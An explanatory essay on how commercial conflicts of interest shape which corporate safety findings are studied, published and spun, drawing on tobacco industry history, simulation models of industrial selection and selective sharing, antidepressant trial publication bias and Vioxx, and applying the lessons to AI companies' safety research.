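# Conflicts of interest in corporate safety research: how commercial incentives can shape which findings are published and how they are reported

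## What a conflict of interest is, and where it can enter a safety study

Companies carry out much of the research on whether their own products are safe. Drug makers run trials of their drugs, social media companies study what their apps do to teenagers, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release. This makes sense because the company usually has the best data, knows the product best and can pay for the work. But the company also has a conflict of interest, because it makes money from the product while deciding which questions its scientists ask, how they test them and which results are released outside the company.

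Faked results are a small part of the problem. A company can give the public a false impression of the risk even if every study it publishes is honest.

### The definition

Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, gave the now standard account in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article for doctors. He distinguished a primary interest, which comes from a person's professional duties, from a secondary interest, such as money. The primary interest is the patient's health for a doctor and finding out what is true for a scientist.

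In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on this work in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Under the committee's definition, people have a conflict of interest when their situation puts them at risk of letting a secondary interest sway them too much in how they judge or handle a primary one. Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the term had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy long before then. He may be right, but the committee's wording has caught on, and the US Office of Research Integrity repeats it in its teaching material.

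Because a conflict of interest is defined by risk, a judge whose sister is the defendant has one before the trial begins, however fair the judge turns out to be. Saying that a researcher has a conflict likewise describes the researcher's situation and implies nothing about character. Most secondary interests, such as wanting to be paid, are legitimate. The wish for pay becomes a problem when it outweighs the duty to get the answer right. The committee adds that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, though it is no more corrupting.

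A conflict of interest is distinct from bias, fraud, and error. Bias is a systematic lean in the results toward one answer, which a conflict may or may not produce. Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing data. Error is an honest mistake, and if nothing favors one result, it should hurt the company about as often as it helps. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* treats unintentional bias as a potentially more serious threat than misconduct, because biased people do not know that their behavior has changed.

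### The interests inside an AI company

The most obvious secondary interest is revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. To meet those commitments, the company has to keep selling new models, and a safety finding that delays a release costs it sales.

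Legal liability can also create a conflict of interest, because a company that studies a hazard creates a record that it knew about the hazard, and a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for that record. The sums could be very large. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

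Regulation is a more complicated interest because it can hurt or help a company. Evidence of harm invites rules, and rules cost money, so companies have a reason to keep quiet. But a company that already has a good safety technique might profit from strict rules that its rivals cannot meet. That gives it a reason to keep the technique secret, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay about why AI companies leave safety work unpublished. Talking about danger is also risky. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

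The value of the company's shares can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, based on figures in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

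Staff own some of these shares on top of their salaries, and staff include the researchers who would have to report bad news. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from its employees at a valuation of $852 billion. The influence of these shares is easy to overstate. The Institute of Medicine committee worried about shares in small biotechnology firms, whose value can depend on a single trial. Few safety studies could change the value of a trillion-dollar company that much, though one that stopped a flagship release might.

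Some companies try to limit the influence of these interests through their legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. This may well make the board less swayed by financial interests, but the researchers still hold their shares.

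The National Academies chapter gives criteria for judging how serious a conflict is. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. The possible harm is greater when a decision affects many people and when few outsiders can hold the decision-maker to account. A salaried researcher with stock is about as close to a company as anyone can be. The researcher also has wide discretion, because AI safety testing is a young field with few standard methods, and the committee observes that standard methods leave less room for improper influence. By these criteria the conflict is severe, but that does not mean companies should stop doing the research. The committee would let a conflict stand where the benefits outweigh the risks, for example where the scientist who holds the patent on a discovery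 is also the one who knows how to test it safely.

### One study from start to finish

Suppose a company sells a chatbot, and a researcher on its safety staff suspects that heavy use makes some people lonelier. Everyone in this example is honest.

A conflict of interest can enter a safety study when a manager decides which research question to approve. "Does heavy use make people lonelier?" could have an answer that costs the company money. "Do people feel better after a conversation?" is also a good question, and it is safer for the company. If there is money for only one study, the manager will probably approve the second.

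The company might also fund distraction research, which is sound research that a company pays for because it points to causes of harm other than the product. Here, that could be a study of how long commutes cause loneliness. Or the company might hire a professor to lead the study of its product. Psychologists disagree in good faith about how to measure loneliness, and some of their methods find smaller effects than others. Picking a professor whose honest methods already tend to find small effects is called industrial selection, and the company doesn't need to ask the professor to change anything. Makers of heart-rhythm drugs did much the same when they funded only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025).

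Even if the researcher keeps the harder question, the study can have design bias, meaning that its comparison, measure, duration or threshold makes the convenient result more likely. A four-week study will miss a harm that takes a year to build up. A comparison of heavy users with light users will miss a harm that both groups suffer. Researchers can make a harm harder to declare by setting a strict statistical threshold, or a benefit easier to declare by setting a lax one. Tests of an AI model's abilities also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training or repeated tries. A model will tend to look safer if testers give it a dangerous task once than if they give it the task a hundred times.

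Preregistration is the usual defense against choosing a study design because it gives a convenient result. Researchers make a public, dated record of their questions and planned analyses before they know the results. But the record protects readers only against choices made after its date. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company that holds the data can try out designs in private and then register the one that came out well.

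Next the researcher needs chat logs, which the company owns. Its lawyers might release only the conversations of adults with open accounts. If the loneliest users are teenagers, or people who have quit, the study will miss them. An outside scientist who wanted to check the study would probably get no logs.

Suppose the results look bad halfway through a study, and the manager considers stopping it. There may be a decent reason to stop, such as the release of a new model that will soon make results about the old one out of date. But nobody else knows whether the manager would have found this reason as persuasive if the results had looked good, and quite possibly the manager doesn't either. Stopping when results look good can also introduce bias, because a team that checks its results every week and stops the first time they look good will report good results too often.

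If the study is completed, it goes to pre-publication review, the internal approval that a paper by company staff must pass before release. Reviewers rightly check for trade secrets and personal data, but they may also consider how the paper would look in the press. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a paper that describes a problem without offering a solution may be especially hard to get approved.

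The reviewers may ask only for changes in wording. Suppose loneliness rose in 12% of heavy users and 6% of light users. Heavy users were twice as likely to become lonelier, but the great majority of users reported no increase. A summary that includes only the second fact is spin, because it makes the result look better than the data support without stating anything false.

Once a study is finished, somebody decides whether to publish it. The danger is selective publication, which means publishing only some finished results, depending on what they show. Suppose the chatbot does make people lonelier, but the effect is modest enough that each study has an even chance of detecting it. The company runs eight studies. On average, four detect the harm and four miss it, and the company publishes only the four that miss it. Each paper is honest, but a reader who takes those four for the whole record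 will calculate that a harmful product had only a one in sixteen chance of passing them all.

The last stage is publicity. The company can present the paper at a product launch and brief reporters about it, or put it on a research page without announcing it. It can also feature or omit the result in its system card, the report on testing and risks that an AI company issues with a new model.

A small bias at each step can produce a large one overall. Suppose each of the eight steps (question, design, data, stopping, review, wording, publication and publicity) loses or softens one in ten of the inconvenient findings that reach it, while every convenient finding passes. Then about 43% (0.9^8) of the inconvenient findings would reach the public intact, compared with all of the convenient ones.

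### Honest reasons for keeping a study private

A safety study may go unpublished for reasons other than a wish to bury its findings. Some studies contain dangerous details, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Others rest on private conversations or would reveal trade secrets. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a study in which makers of self-driving cars worried that sharing crash data would show rivals how their systems work. The essay also gives a reason specific to AI, which is that a model trained on published accounts of AI misbehavior might learn to misbehave.

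Practical reasons probably matter more. Writing a good paper takes months, and the people who could write it have a product to ship. A researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author that teams "do some calculus", weighing the usefulness of a paper against the effort of publishing it. Other results are too weak or preliminary to be worth a paper, and a premature alarm could make people less likely to believe the next one. The essay's author thinks such neutral explanations likely account for most unpublished safety research, but is much less confident about companies' reasons than about the fact that they hold some work back.

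These reasons for withholding findings have limits. A company can justify leaving out dangerous details, but usually not the conclusion. Privacy justifies publishing totals instead of transcripts. Lack of time should hold back favorable and unfavorable results about equally often, so it is a poor explanation if a company's unpublished studies are mostly unfavorable.

### How to detect bias when each study is honest

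That last test requires someone to see the unpublished studies. Investigators generally can't detect this kind of bias from a single paper, however closely they read it, because the bias lies in how the paper relates to everything around it. They can make three comparisons.

A funding effect exists when sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than independent studies of the same question do. Researchers have measured this effect most thoroughly in drug trials. Measuring it doesn't require confidential documents, but the two groups of studies may differ for reasons other than bias. For example, companies may pay for large trials only of products that already look promising. The comparison also requires independent studies, and there may be none where the company holds the only data.

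Comparing all of a company's studies with the ones it published gives stronger evidence of selective publication, because both sets come from the same company. But someone outside the company has to hold the full record. In medicine, regulators and public trial registries do this. Journals that publish research on technology do not typically require registration, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Even a complete record will not expose design bias if every study in it has the same convenient design.

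Finally, one can compare a company's internal documents with its public statements. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice what asbestos did to lungs, because their own workers fell ill, and they kept the finding to themselves. This evidence can show what a company knew and when, which the other comparisons cannot, but it usually takes a leak or a lawsuit to get. Leaked documents are also a selection, made by someone with a grievance or a case to win.

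### Is it fair to judge a finding by its funder?

Company scientists often find concerns about conflicts of interest unfair. They argue that rejecting a claim because of who makes it is the ad hominem fallacy. In their view, a study is sound or unsound regardless of who paid for it, so critics should examine its methods rather than its funding. Doctors raised a similar objection with the Institute of Medicine committee, asking to be judged on their decisions rather than their finances.

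Who funded a safety study matters because much of what determines how much weight it deserves is not in the paper. Readers can't see the designs that were abandoned or the related studies that were never published, and the funding source is evidence about them. Funding is irrelevant to a company's mathematical proof, because a reader can check every step.

Suppose that a study of a harmless product reports no harm 90% of the time, and that a study of a harmful product misses the harm 30% of the time. A report of no harm is then three times as likely if the product is harmless. A reader who was 50% confident that the product is harmless should be 75% confident after seeing such a report.

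Now suppose that the company runs three such studies and publishes one that reports no harm, if there is one. There will be one 99.9% of the time if the product is harmless and about 66% of the time if it is harmful. The published paper may be the same, word for word, and its reasoning just as good, but it is weaker evidence because it is now only one and a half times as likely to appear if the product is harmless as if it is harmful. The reader should therefore be only about 60% confident that the product is harmless. If the company could show that it had run only one study, the reader could go back to 75%.

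Company funding is a reason to trust a paper's findings less, but not to dismiss them. How much less depends on how much the company could have hidden. By the same reasoning, a finding deserves extra weight if it really does hurt its funder.

The National Academies chapter gives a more practical reply, which is that most people who depend on a study cannot judge it for themselves, and the experts who can may not finish judging it until after the damage is done. It adds that many research decisions are close calls, and readers have to trust that the researcher made them for the sake of the truth.

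### The interests of independent researchers

Researchers who are independent of the company still have interests of their own. The Office of Research Integrity finds that nonfinancial conflicts, such as the wish for recognition, occur throughout academic research. A professor who became famous for showing that chatbots harm people has a reputation to lose if chatbots turn out to be harmless. Campaigners have causes, and their donors have views about what the research should find.

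For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee, a policy manager at a non-profit, complained that much of the evidence comes from companies with "business incentives" to make their models look extremely robust, and that people believe it because they assume the companies have the best scientists. The complaint is fair, though non-profits have incentives of their own because they also compete for money and attention. Another interviewee suspected that people in AI safety look down on work from traditional universities.

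Independent researchers have interests too, but these vary and conflict with one another. One professor may build a career on the harm that chatbots do, and another on the claim that the panic is overblown, and neither can stop the other from publishing. A company's scientists, however, all work for the same employer, which can stop any of them from publishing.

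## Tobacco: paying for research to keep a settled question open

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's largest-circulation magazine, reported the growing evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. Six months later, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital finished a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumors. The cigarette makers panicked, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which draws on work by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to counter the research with their own.

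The cigarette companies' effort to keep the question open began with the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers in 1954. *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005) describes two statements in the advertisement that later became central to the government's case. The companies said that there was too little evidence to call smoking a cause of any disease, and they promised to pay for independent research on the question and disclose the results. By then, scientists had published at least five studies of smoking and disease in people.

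### The research committee

To carry out the promise, the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. They hired C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist, to run it. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable research and questioned the rest.

The committee also funded serious scientists, including Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies found this useful because it gave them something other than cigarettes to blame. Hueper's work is a classic case of distraction research, and other industries have copied the tactic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on how lack of exercise causes obesity, and that fossil fuel companies sponsored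 work on personal carbon footprints.

Individual studies in distraction research are hard to object to. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and proving it helped workers. A committee on smoking even has a good scientific reason to fund such work, since anyone measuring the effect of cigarettes has to account for other causes of the disease. The objection has to be to the whole list of grants and to how the sponsor uses the results. The asbestos findings could have helped the tobacco companies estimate the effect of cigarettes more accurately, but the companies used them to suggest that there was no effect to estimate.

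### What the documents showed

Historians and judges know how the committee worked because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their files. The largest began in 1999, when the US government accused the major cigarette makers of running a half-century racketeering scheme to deceive the public. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury and ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006).

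Part of the ruling concerns the council's "special projects", which bypassed the board of scientific advisers that reviewed the council's ordinary grants. The companies' lawyers helped choose these projects. Kessler discusses them alongside the industry's efforts to develop expert witnesses and the special accounts through which lawyers paid for other research. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her description of lawyers who supported friendly witnesses with research grants, paid them "enormous fees" and often hid their ties to the industry.

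A lawyer has a duty to look for evidence that helps the client, but no duty to look for evidence that helps the other side. This is a proper way to prepare for a trial but a bad way to find out whether cigarettes cause cancer. Under Thompson's definition, serving the client, which is a lawyer's primary interest, is a secondary interest for a scientist.

The documents also showed that the companies knew more than they admitted. In July 1961 their trade group, the Tobacco Institute, told newspapers that recent findings tended to "weaken rather than support" the claim that smoking was a major contributor to lung cancer. Kessler found that the companies had privately recognized the growing evidence against cigarettes before 1964. According to her ruling, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, they also "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents".

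The companies denied all this. One of their lawyers argued that the executives who met in December 1953 did not intend to defraud anyone, and that in the 1960s it was still reasonable to say that nobody had proved the link. The second argument has some merit, because Kessler herself found that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964, after the companies ran their advertisement. A scientist could honestly have asked for more evidence in 1955, but would have had trouble defending the industry's position after 1964. Whatever the state of the evidence, a company could not honestly promise to disclose what it learned and then withhold it.

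Kessler did not accept all of the government's allegations. For example, she found that it had not proved that the companies chose not to sell less dangerous cigarettes. The evidence before her was also incomplete. According to the US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, eleven senior people at Philip Morris broke her order to preserve documents, and she fined the company $2.75 million.

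The remedies came late. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay billions of dollars and accept limits on marketing. The Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute have both since closed. In the racketeering case, the government asked for $280 billion in past revenue, but an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the law allowed only remedies aimed at future violations. The appeals court upheld Kessler's ruling in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, 56 years after the Frank Statement.

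### Reviews of passive smoking

From the 1970s the industry also faced the question of whether smoke harms the people around the smoker. Government lawyers quoted industry documents in which the stated aim was to "keep the controversy alive". Review articles are useful for that because doctors and officials who lack time to read dozens of studies will read a review instead.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, of the University of California, collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 on the health effects of passive smoking for *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998). Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

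Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Of the 31 reviews by affiliated authors, 29 (94%) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the 75 other reviews (13%).

Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, because differences in quality or in the diseases covered could have explained why the industry's reviews reached different conclusions. Affiliation with the industry was the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.

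Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as others to find no harm (94% against 13%). A British Medical Journal news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that they were "88 times more likely", but 88 is an adjusted odds ratio. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 among affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 among the others, an unadjusted ratio of about 94. The estimate of 88 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, because only two affiliated reviews reached the opposite conclusion. Even an odds ratio of 16 would be a very large funding effect.

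Readers at the time had little chance of allowing for it. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

### Industrial selection

Barnes and Bero's figures cannot show whether money changed anyone's mind. The industry may just have paid people who already thought the evidence was weak. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that, even without changing anyone's mind, choosing whom to pay is enough to mislead a whole field.

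Their main example is heart-rhythm drugs. An irregular heartbeat sets off most heart attacks, so cardiologists hoped that drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives, but they disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which was expensive and took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became steadier, which took days or weeks. The drug companies looked for partners among researchers who used the quick method. When Winkle began to suspect deadly side effects and test more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views did not change, chaired the companies' conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs.

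Company-funded researchers published a great deal and went on to write textbooks and advise regulators. During the 1980s the quick method became the default, even among researchers who took no money from industry. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing people. They are estimated to have killed tens of thousands, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. As far as Holman and Bruner can tell, nobody had faked or even slanted a result.

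To rule out unconscious bias from funding as an explanation, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding has no effect on what scientists believe. Twenty simulated scientists compare giving patients a drug with giving them nothing. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. Each scientist measures success a little differently, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. The scientists share their data and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

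Occasionally a scientist leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies the method of an existing scientist and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials. The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method biases results in the drug's favor by more than a set amount.

Suppose that four of the twenty scientists have such methods and that everyone runs 75 trials in each round. The four produce 20% of the data and train about 20% of the newcomers. If the company then pays each of them for another 100 trials, both shares rise to about 37%, even though no one has changed a belief or a method for the money. The newcomers they train will then qualify for company money too.

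In the simulations, even modest company funding made the group much less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The funding had no such effect when all the scientists used the same method, because the company could not then select scientists by method.

Independent funding, the obvious remedy, can backfire. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that gave grants to the most productive scientists, the group did worse, because the company's money had helped make those scientists productive. The group did better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when choosing whom to fund. Real agencies might find this hard, since it means disregarding good work by good scientists.

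The model probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it leaves out the arguments real cardiologists had about one another's methods. Industry-funded researchers also played leading roles in the trial that exposed the drugs' harm. But the trial's results came ten years after Lown warned in print that such drugs could threaten survival.

### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also mislead people without funding any research. Weatherall and colleagues model this with simulated scientists who choose between two actions. Action A works half the time and action B works slightly more often, though at first nobody knows this. For tobacco, B might be giving up smoking. The scientists test the actions, share their results and usually come to agree on B.

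The model also includes policymakers, who do no research. They all start out leaning toward A, and each listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist watches every scientist and passes on to the policymakers only the results in which B did badly. All of these results are real, but under many settings the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

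The propagandist can do this because small studies often point the wrong way by chance. Suppose that 50% of people develop a cough in a given year, and that 55% of those who use a certain product do. A study of ten users will find no excess if five or fewer cough, which happens about half the time (26% if an even split doesn't count). The chance of finding no excess falls to about 18% with 100 users and about 0.1% with 1,000.

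So the number of reassuring studies depends heavily on how scientists divide up their work. With 1,000 users to study in all, they could expect the following:

| Number of studies | Users in each | Chance that a study finds no excess | Reassuring studies expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 50% | about 50 |
| 10 | 100 | about 18% | about 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 0.1% | almost none |

The users are equally unhealthy in every row, but in the top row the product's maker has about 50 honestly conducted studies to mail to doctors. If a doctor pooled those 50, only about 42% of the users in them would have a cough, and the product would seem to prevent coughs. Selective publication exaggerates the benefits of drugs in the same way.

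Ten selected studies can be enough to mislead a doctor who starts out thinking it equally likely that 55% or 45% of users cough. A study in which four users out of ten cough is about one and a half times as likely if the true figure is 45%. After ten such studies, the doctor would be 98% sure that the product is good for people if he or she took them for a fair sample.

Weatherall and colleagues varied the settings and found that small effects and small studies help the propagandist, because both produce more stray results. It also helps if each policymaker listens to only a few scientists. Having more scientists in the field may not protect the public, because a policymaker who has time to listen to five scientists will still hear from five, while the propagandist has more results to choose from. A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist, who can keep mailing out results until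 it ends.

In another version, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only those with convenient results. This strategy works best when the studies are as small as possible. In many cases, though, it is less effective than passing on other people's results, which is also cheaper and harder to detect. A company that passes on other people's results need not have any conflicted scientists on its payroll, and a rule requiring researchers to disclose their funding would not affect it.

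Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, US broadcasters had to give balanced coverage of controversial topics, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its science on the air. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one result from each side in every round. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than if they had seen all the evidence.

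The policymakers in these simulations don't take into account who is sending them studies, or why. Someone who knew that the propagandist was choosing the results would discount them, and Weatherall and colleagues agree that this might help. But they warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave people permanently divided.

A simulation also can't prove that this method delayed the regulation of cigarettes. Regulation might have been slow anyway, because smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians. The simulation shows that the method could have worked, and historical documents show that the companies used it. Any estimate of how many years it delayed regulation is still a guess.

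Several sensible remedies follow from the model. Funders can pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. Scientists can combine their small studies before publishing, so that nobody can single out one with an unusual result. Universities can give more credit for a large study that finds no effect than for several small ones with striking results.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

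Critics often compare technology companies to the tobacco industry, and at least one Meta employee has done the same. The comparison is weaker than it looks, for several reasons.

Tobacco companies sold one product, and although cigarettes have other harms, the industry's main problem in 1953 was lung cancer. Its aim was to keep open the single question of whether smoking caused it. AI has no single safety question like this. A model might be safe for children but helpful to hackers, and the next version might be the reverse. Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster. A 1950s study of smokers still counted against cigarettes in the 1970s, but an AI company can often truthfully say that it no longer sells the model that did badly in a test.

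The outside evidence against cigarettes was also strong from early on. Researchers could ask people whether they smoked and see who fell ill, without the manufacturers' help. But companies hold most of the evidence on digital products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say it is as if only oil companies had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. In this respect, AI and social media companies are more worrying than the tobacco companies were.

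For some questions, however, outsiders are in a better position to study AI than they were to study tobacco. Anyone with access to a released model can give it the same dangerous request 1,000 times in an afternoon, so chance results from tiny samples should be less of a problem. Studies of slow effects on people, such as loneliness, are much more like the early research on smoking because they need many users and a lot of time.

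The two models apply to AI research better than the tobacco history does, because they don't require anyone to lie. Industrial selection depends on researchers honestly disagreeing about methods, as they do in AI safety. Selective sharing depends on many noisy studies and an audience that can follow only a few of them, as in parts of AI research. Neither model is evidence of whether any AI company behaves this way.

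The clearest difference from tobacco is that AI companies often publish warnings about their own products, whereas no cigarette maker in the 1950s told investors that its business might contribute to human extinction. Hiscott (2025) argues for the comparison with tobacco in *Smokescreen* but concedes this point. Hiscott also offers a cynical explanation for the warnings, that leaders who stress the danger may be presenting themselves as the only people who can deal with it.

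A general warning does a company less harm than a specific finding. "AI could be catastrophic" doesn't give customers a reason to avoid any particular model. The tobacco companies held back specific evidence that the products they were selling made people ill. AI companies do publish some findings of that kind in their system cards, which is more than the tobacco companies did, but outsiders can't tell how many others they have withheld.

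## Drug trials: results that regulators saw and journal readers did not

Courts had to force the tobacco companies to hand over their files, but drug companies must give regulators a large part of theirs in order to sell new drugs. In the United States, a company must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its drug works. It must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application, along with a protocol that fixes how the researchers will collect and analyze the data. Afterward it must report the results obtained with those methods and submit the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyze.

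Doctors mostly learn about drugs from journals, which for a long time had no such rules. A company could submit only some of its trials and lead with whichever result looked best. Because regulators had their own records of the same trials, outsiders could compare those records with the journal articles.

### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, including Prozac, Paxil and Zoloft, with journal articles about the same trials. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, had worked as a medical reviewer at the FDA. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, the five researchers used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.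 They then looked for a journal article about each trial. If they couldn't find one, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure specified in advance in the trial protocol. "Questionable" trials include those in which the drug did not beat the placebo on the primary outcome but did on several secondary ones.

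| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA's files covered 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients compared with 153), so their size does not explain why they were not published.

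The 11 unsuccessful trials that were published as positive are examples of spin. In each trial, the drug did not perform significantly better than the placebo on the primary outcome, but the article presented another result as the main one. Two of the articles gave the primary result less prominence, and nine omitted it.

Such a switch is easy to make because trials measure many outcomes. Suppose a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of significantly favoring the drug by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 22% (1 − 0.975^10). Outcomes in real trials overlap, which lowers the figure, but a company that can pick its main outcome afterward still has several chances at a favorable result. Turner and colleagues object to choosing methods after the results are in, but they don't claim that the methods in the protocols were better than the ones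 in the articles.

The drugs also appeared more effective in the journal articles than in the FDA's data. The average effect size was 0.41 in the articles, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. Effect size here is the difference between the average improvement on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If improvement follows a bell curve, the average patient on the drug did better than about 62% of patients on placebo according to the FDA's data, and about 66% according to the journal articles.

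When Turner and colleagues used the FDA's figures for the published trials alone, the effect was 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the increase, and differences between the articles and the FDA's reviews of the same trials account for the other 0.04. Requiring companies to publish every trial, but letting them write the articles as they pleased, would have removed only part of the problem.

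All 12 drugs appeared 11% to 69% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. Each drug still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all of its trials, so the drugs did work. But doctors who relied on the journals had reason to overestimate the benefit when they weighed it against the side effects.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies never submitted the missing trials or journals rejected them as uninteresting. They excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in print in some form. Editors' preference for positive results is a weaker explanation for the 11 rewritten trials, since rejecting a paper doesn't change its main outcome. But editors or reviewers could have asked to see the protocols, and it seems few did.

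### Why leaving out trials inflates an effect

Suppose a drug has a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations and companies test it in many trials, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo. The measured effect will vary by chance from trial to trial, with a standard error of about 0.14 (the square root of 2/100). A trial has to measure an effect of at least about 0.28 (1.96 × 0.14) to be significant at the usual 5% level.

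The smallest measured effect that counts as a success is larger than the true effect, so every successful trial must overestimate it. About 29% of the trials will succeed, and they will measure an average effect of about 0.37. If journals publish only the successful trials, readers will think the drug works nearly twice as well as it does, although nobody has altered any data.

The exaggeration depends heavily on the size of the trials:

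| Patients in each group | Trials that reach significance | Average effect in those trials (true effect 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 200 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 81% | 0.22 |

The error can also spread to later research. Researchers who believe the published effect of 0.37 will calculate that they need about 115 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is 0.20, their chance is only about 33%, so most such trials will miss it. The next team will make the same mistake if journals don't publish those results.

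### Vioxx: how a published trial can understate a harm

A published article can give readers an unfair picture of a trial. Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding, and Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported 2.1 confirmed ulcers, bleeds or similar events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx, compared with 4.5 on naproxen.

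Patients on Vioxx also had more heart attacks, 17 against 4 in the data behind the article.

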